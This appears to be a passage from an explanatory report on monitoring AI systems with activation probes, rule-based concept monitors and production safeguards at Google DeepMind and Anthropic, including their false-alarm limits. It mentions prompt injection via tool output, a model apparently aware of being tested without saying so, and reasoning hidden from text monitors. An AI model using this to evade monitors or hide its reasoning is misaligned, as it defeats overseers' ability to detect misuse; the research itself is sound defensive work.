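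Mahato and Ren recorded the activations at one point in the network at every step. Automatic rules set the time of failure in each failed episode as the first moment when the robot picked up the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress, or as the end of the episode if none of these happened. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the last 20 steps before the failure from much earlier steps and from successful episodes. They tested whether it could pick out the last 15 steps within failed episodes. A simpler monitor used only the difference between the average activations of failed and successful episodes. The table gives both monitors' AUROC values with the rectangle in place.

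| Monitor | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.952 | 0.801 | 0.972 |
| Difference of averages | 0.666 | 0.585 | 0.654 |

One monitor had no access to activations and measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly. Its AUROC was 0.496, which is no better than chance.

The probe's score of 0.972 is probably too optimistic. Its training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have recognized situations from training. It may also have learned to tell how far an episode had progressed. If many failures were timeouts, elapsed time alone would rank the last steps highest. Mahato and Ren acknowledge the overlap and the possibility that the probe tracks progress, and they describe the result as separability in hindsight, not prediction.

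The probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 when it was tested, without retraining, on images that shifted as if the camera were shaking. This is still above the chance level of 0.5, so the probe had learned something more general than the presence of a black rectangle, but much of its performance did not carry over. A third disturbance changed the colors and caused no failures in 100 episodes. This is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on normal images, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

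### How a high AUROC and constant false alarms coexist

Mahato and Ren then turned the scores into warnings. They set the threshold so that 5% of the steps in episodes with normal images scored above it. Two such steps in a row triggered a warning, which lasted three steps and was followed by a pause of five. In episodes with normal images, the layer-16 probe's warnings were active during only 2.63% of the steps, but there were still 3.32 warnings per episode. These figures imply that an episode lasted about 380 steps, long enough for warnings that are rare per step to occur several times.

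A better AUROC would not have changed the 5%, because the researchers chose that number. Most alarms can be false even if the monitor catches nearly all failures, because steps shortly before a failure are rare. Suppose 3% of steps come shortly before a failure, and the scores for normal and pre-failure steps follow bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.972. A threshold that 5% of normal steps exceed would catch about 86% of the pre-failure steps. In 1,000 steps, the monitor would raise about 26 correct alarms and 48 or 49 false ones.

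Some of the 3.32 warnings may have been correct, because the robot often fails even with normal images. But if 43% of the episodes failed and each failure produced two correct warnings, there would be fewer than one correct warning per episode on average.

Reacting to the warnings also changed the monitor's inputs. When the robot received a dummy action during each warning, the probe's AUROC with the rectangle in place fell from 0.972 to 0.815. The warnings in this test had a lead time of 182 steps. Warnings that early count as false alarms by the probe's own definition, because it had learned to classify steps that far from a failure as normal.

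### From probe scores to alarm policies

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, have the same problem. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that a probe's score becomes a usable alarm only after its designers have specified eight things:

- the target
- the information available to a competing monitor
- which cases count as the same and must not appear in both training and test data
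- when the monitor reads the activations
- the unit in which to count alarms
- the competing monitor
- how to set the threshold
- the costs

The unit matters because an agent may give its monitor many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If there are *n* independent chances and each has a false-alarm rate of *p*, the rate per task is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a rate of 5%, ten chances give 40% and twenty give 64%.

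Designers may also have too little data to be confident that the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose they set the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent safe tasks. The probability that the true false-alarm rate is above α is then (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, they need 59 safe tasks, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 10%, they need 29.

Gao applied these requirements to four detection tasks. The first was to recognize high-stakes requests, and the second was to predict, before a small Llama model wrote anything, whether it would refuse a request. In the third, AgentDojo, a tool returned text containing an attacker's instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor had to predict whether a browser agent would fail.

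The competing monitors read the same text that the model had received up to that point. This is a demanding comparison because the model computes its activations from that text, so they can make the information in it easier to use but cannot add any. The table shows the share of bad cases each monitor caught with its threshold set for at most 5% false alarms.

| Task | AUROC: text / activations | Caught: text | Caught: activations | Caught: both combined |
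|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.940 / 0.945 | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Refusals | 0.899 / 0.934 | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| AgentDojo | 0.786 / 0.803 | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.850 / 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Activations clearly helped with the first two tasks, although no monitor reached Gao's minimum detection rate of 80%. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent safe cases for setting the threshold, so Gao left the monitors for that benchmark switched off instead of reporting a misleading false-alarm rate of zero.

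On AgentDojo, a different monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts but caught none of the 38 bad cases. In a simplified example of how this can happen, every unsafe attempt scores 8, while 95% of safe attempts score lower and 5% score 9, giving an AUROC of 0.95. If each case consists of ten attempts, as in this test, about 40% of entirely safe cases contain a 9. To keep false alarms below 5% of cases, the threshold must be too high to flag a 9, so the monitor also misses every unsafe attempt.

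The thresholds did not transfer well to new AgentDojo cases either. When Gao set them for 10% false alarms, the activation monitor had 18.7% and the combined monitor had 20%. But grouping ten attempts is a stress test for systems that retry tasks, and an agent that runs once would have fewer false alarms. The test also had fewer than the 40 bad cases Gao planned. It is good evidence that a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

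Designers who choose a probe by its AUROC can pick the wrong one. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar probe for the 5% setting did worse than the original, so this training method is not a reliable improvement.

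### Rules over concepts

False alarms can also come from a vague target. A probe trained on hate speech may react to any discussion of ethnicity. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) splits such targets into smaller concepts and combines them with written rules. Its 23 concepts include making a threat, discussing taxes and telling someone to click on something. The tax-scam rule is "threat AND taxation". The phishing rule requires the model to be creating content and also telling someone to click, asking for something, or dealing with personal information.

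GAVEL works in four steps:

1. Designers collect about 300 short texts for each concept and ask the model to revise each one while thinking about the concept. They record the activations from several layers as it writes.
2. They train a small recurrent network to recognize the concepts. It can detect several at once.
3. During operation, the network checks the activations of each new piece of text and records which concepts have appeared in the conversation.
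4. If the recorded concepts satisfy a rule, the monitor raises an alarm or stops the reply.

This brings back the readable, editable rules of classical safety monitors. Someone can allow a harmless combination of concepts by editing a rule, without retraining the network. But a learned classifier still detects the concepts, so a rule is only as reliable as that classifier. Rozenfeld and colleagues usually apply each rule to the whole conversation, which can connect unrelated passages. For example, a user who asks about a tax return and later asks for a threatening line for a film villain could set off the tax-scam rule.

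The GAVEL evaluation used the open model Mistral-7B and covered nine kinds of misuse. Each kind had 100 harmful test conversations and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects, all written by GPT-4.1. The table gives averages over the nine kinds.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms on similar harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | Under 1% |
| Activation classifier for each kind of misuse | 0.97 | 7% |
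| Llama Guard 4, which reads the text | 0.87 | 3% |

The classifier's worst result was on phishing, where it flagged 35% of the harmless conversations and GAVEL flagged none. GAVEL's examples were in English, but in tests on four kinds of misuse it also caught 86–98% of the harmful conversations in Spanish and Mandarin. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model needed for each token.

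GAVEL's false-alarm rate was much higher on ordinary conversations from other datasets: 0.8% on DialogueSum and 8.8% on UltraChat. GPT-4.1 wrote both the conversations in the main test and the texts used to teach GAVEL its concepts, which may have made that test unusually easy and could explain the gap.

GAVEL did outperform a text monitor when the harmful content was hard to see. GPT-4, told what to look for, matched GAVEL on plain conversations. But when Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted the harmful passages with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL caught over 85% in every category. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might do much better.

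### What AI laboratories run in production

Google DeepMind uses probes in the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the company's deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that reads every prompt. In tests, the best results came from using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The published error rates come from these tests, not from the deployed system.

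Anthropic has published figures from real traffic. Its system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the probe by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues to check every exchange for dangerous information about weapons. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model examines the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

With logits of 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier, the combined logit is −0.7, so the classifier's score can outweigh a moderate warning from the probe. The combination works well partly because the probe and classifier make different mistakes. Their scores agreed less than those of two separate language models.

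The company ran this system on its traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor normally scores traffic without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. The availability cost was therefore at most 0.0005, compared with 0.066 for the gray-box monitor in the runway experiment. But the tasks are very different, because most users never ask about anything resembling a chemical weapon, whereas every runway image is a possible error. People with legitimate scientific questions probably face more false alarms than the average user, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

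Nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the system missed in real traffic. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attacks, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous system. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because at the old rate testers would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attacks, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. Attackers who learn how a monitor works may also find ways around it.

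Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which adds a short instruction after each reply to make Claude write a brief assessment with a priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model can reuse the internal states already stored for the conversation, as in the study of sycophancy monitors. Unlike a probe, the method produces an explanation that people can read.

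On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can also be wrong. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 14 would be correct, so self-assessment is better suited to selecting conversations for further checks than to blocking them automatically. Anthropic uses it as an additional layer of defense and reports that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

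Another approach translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A closer reconstruction requires a more informative description, but nothing in the training requires the description to be true. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

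Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic considers this work increasingly urgent because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.
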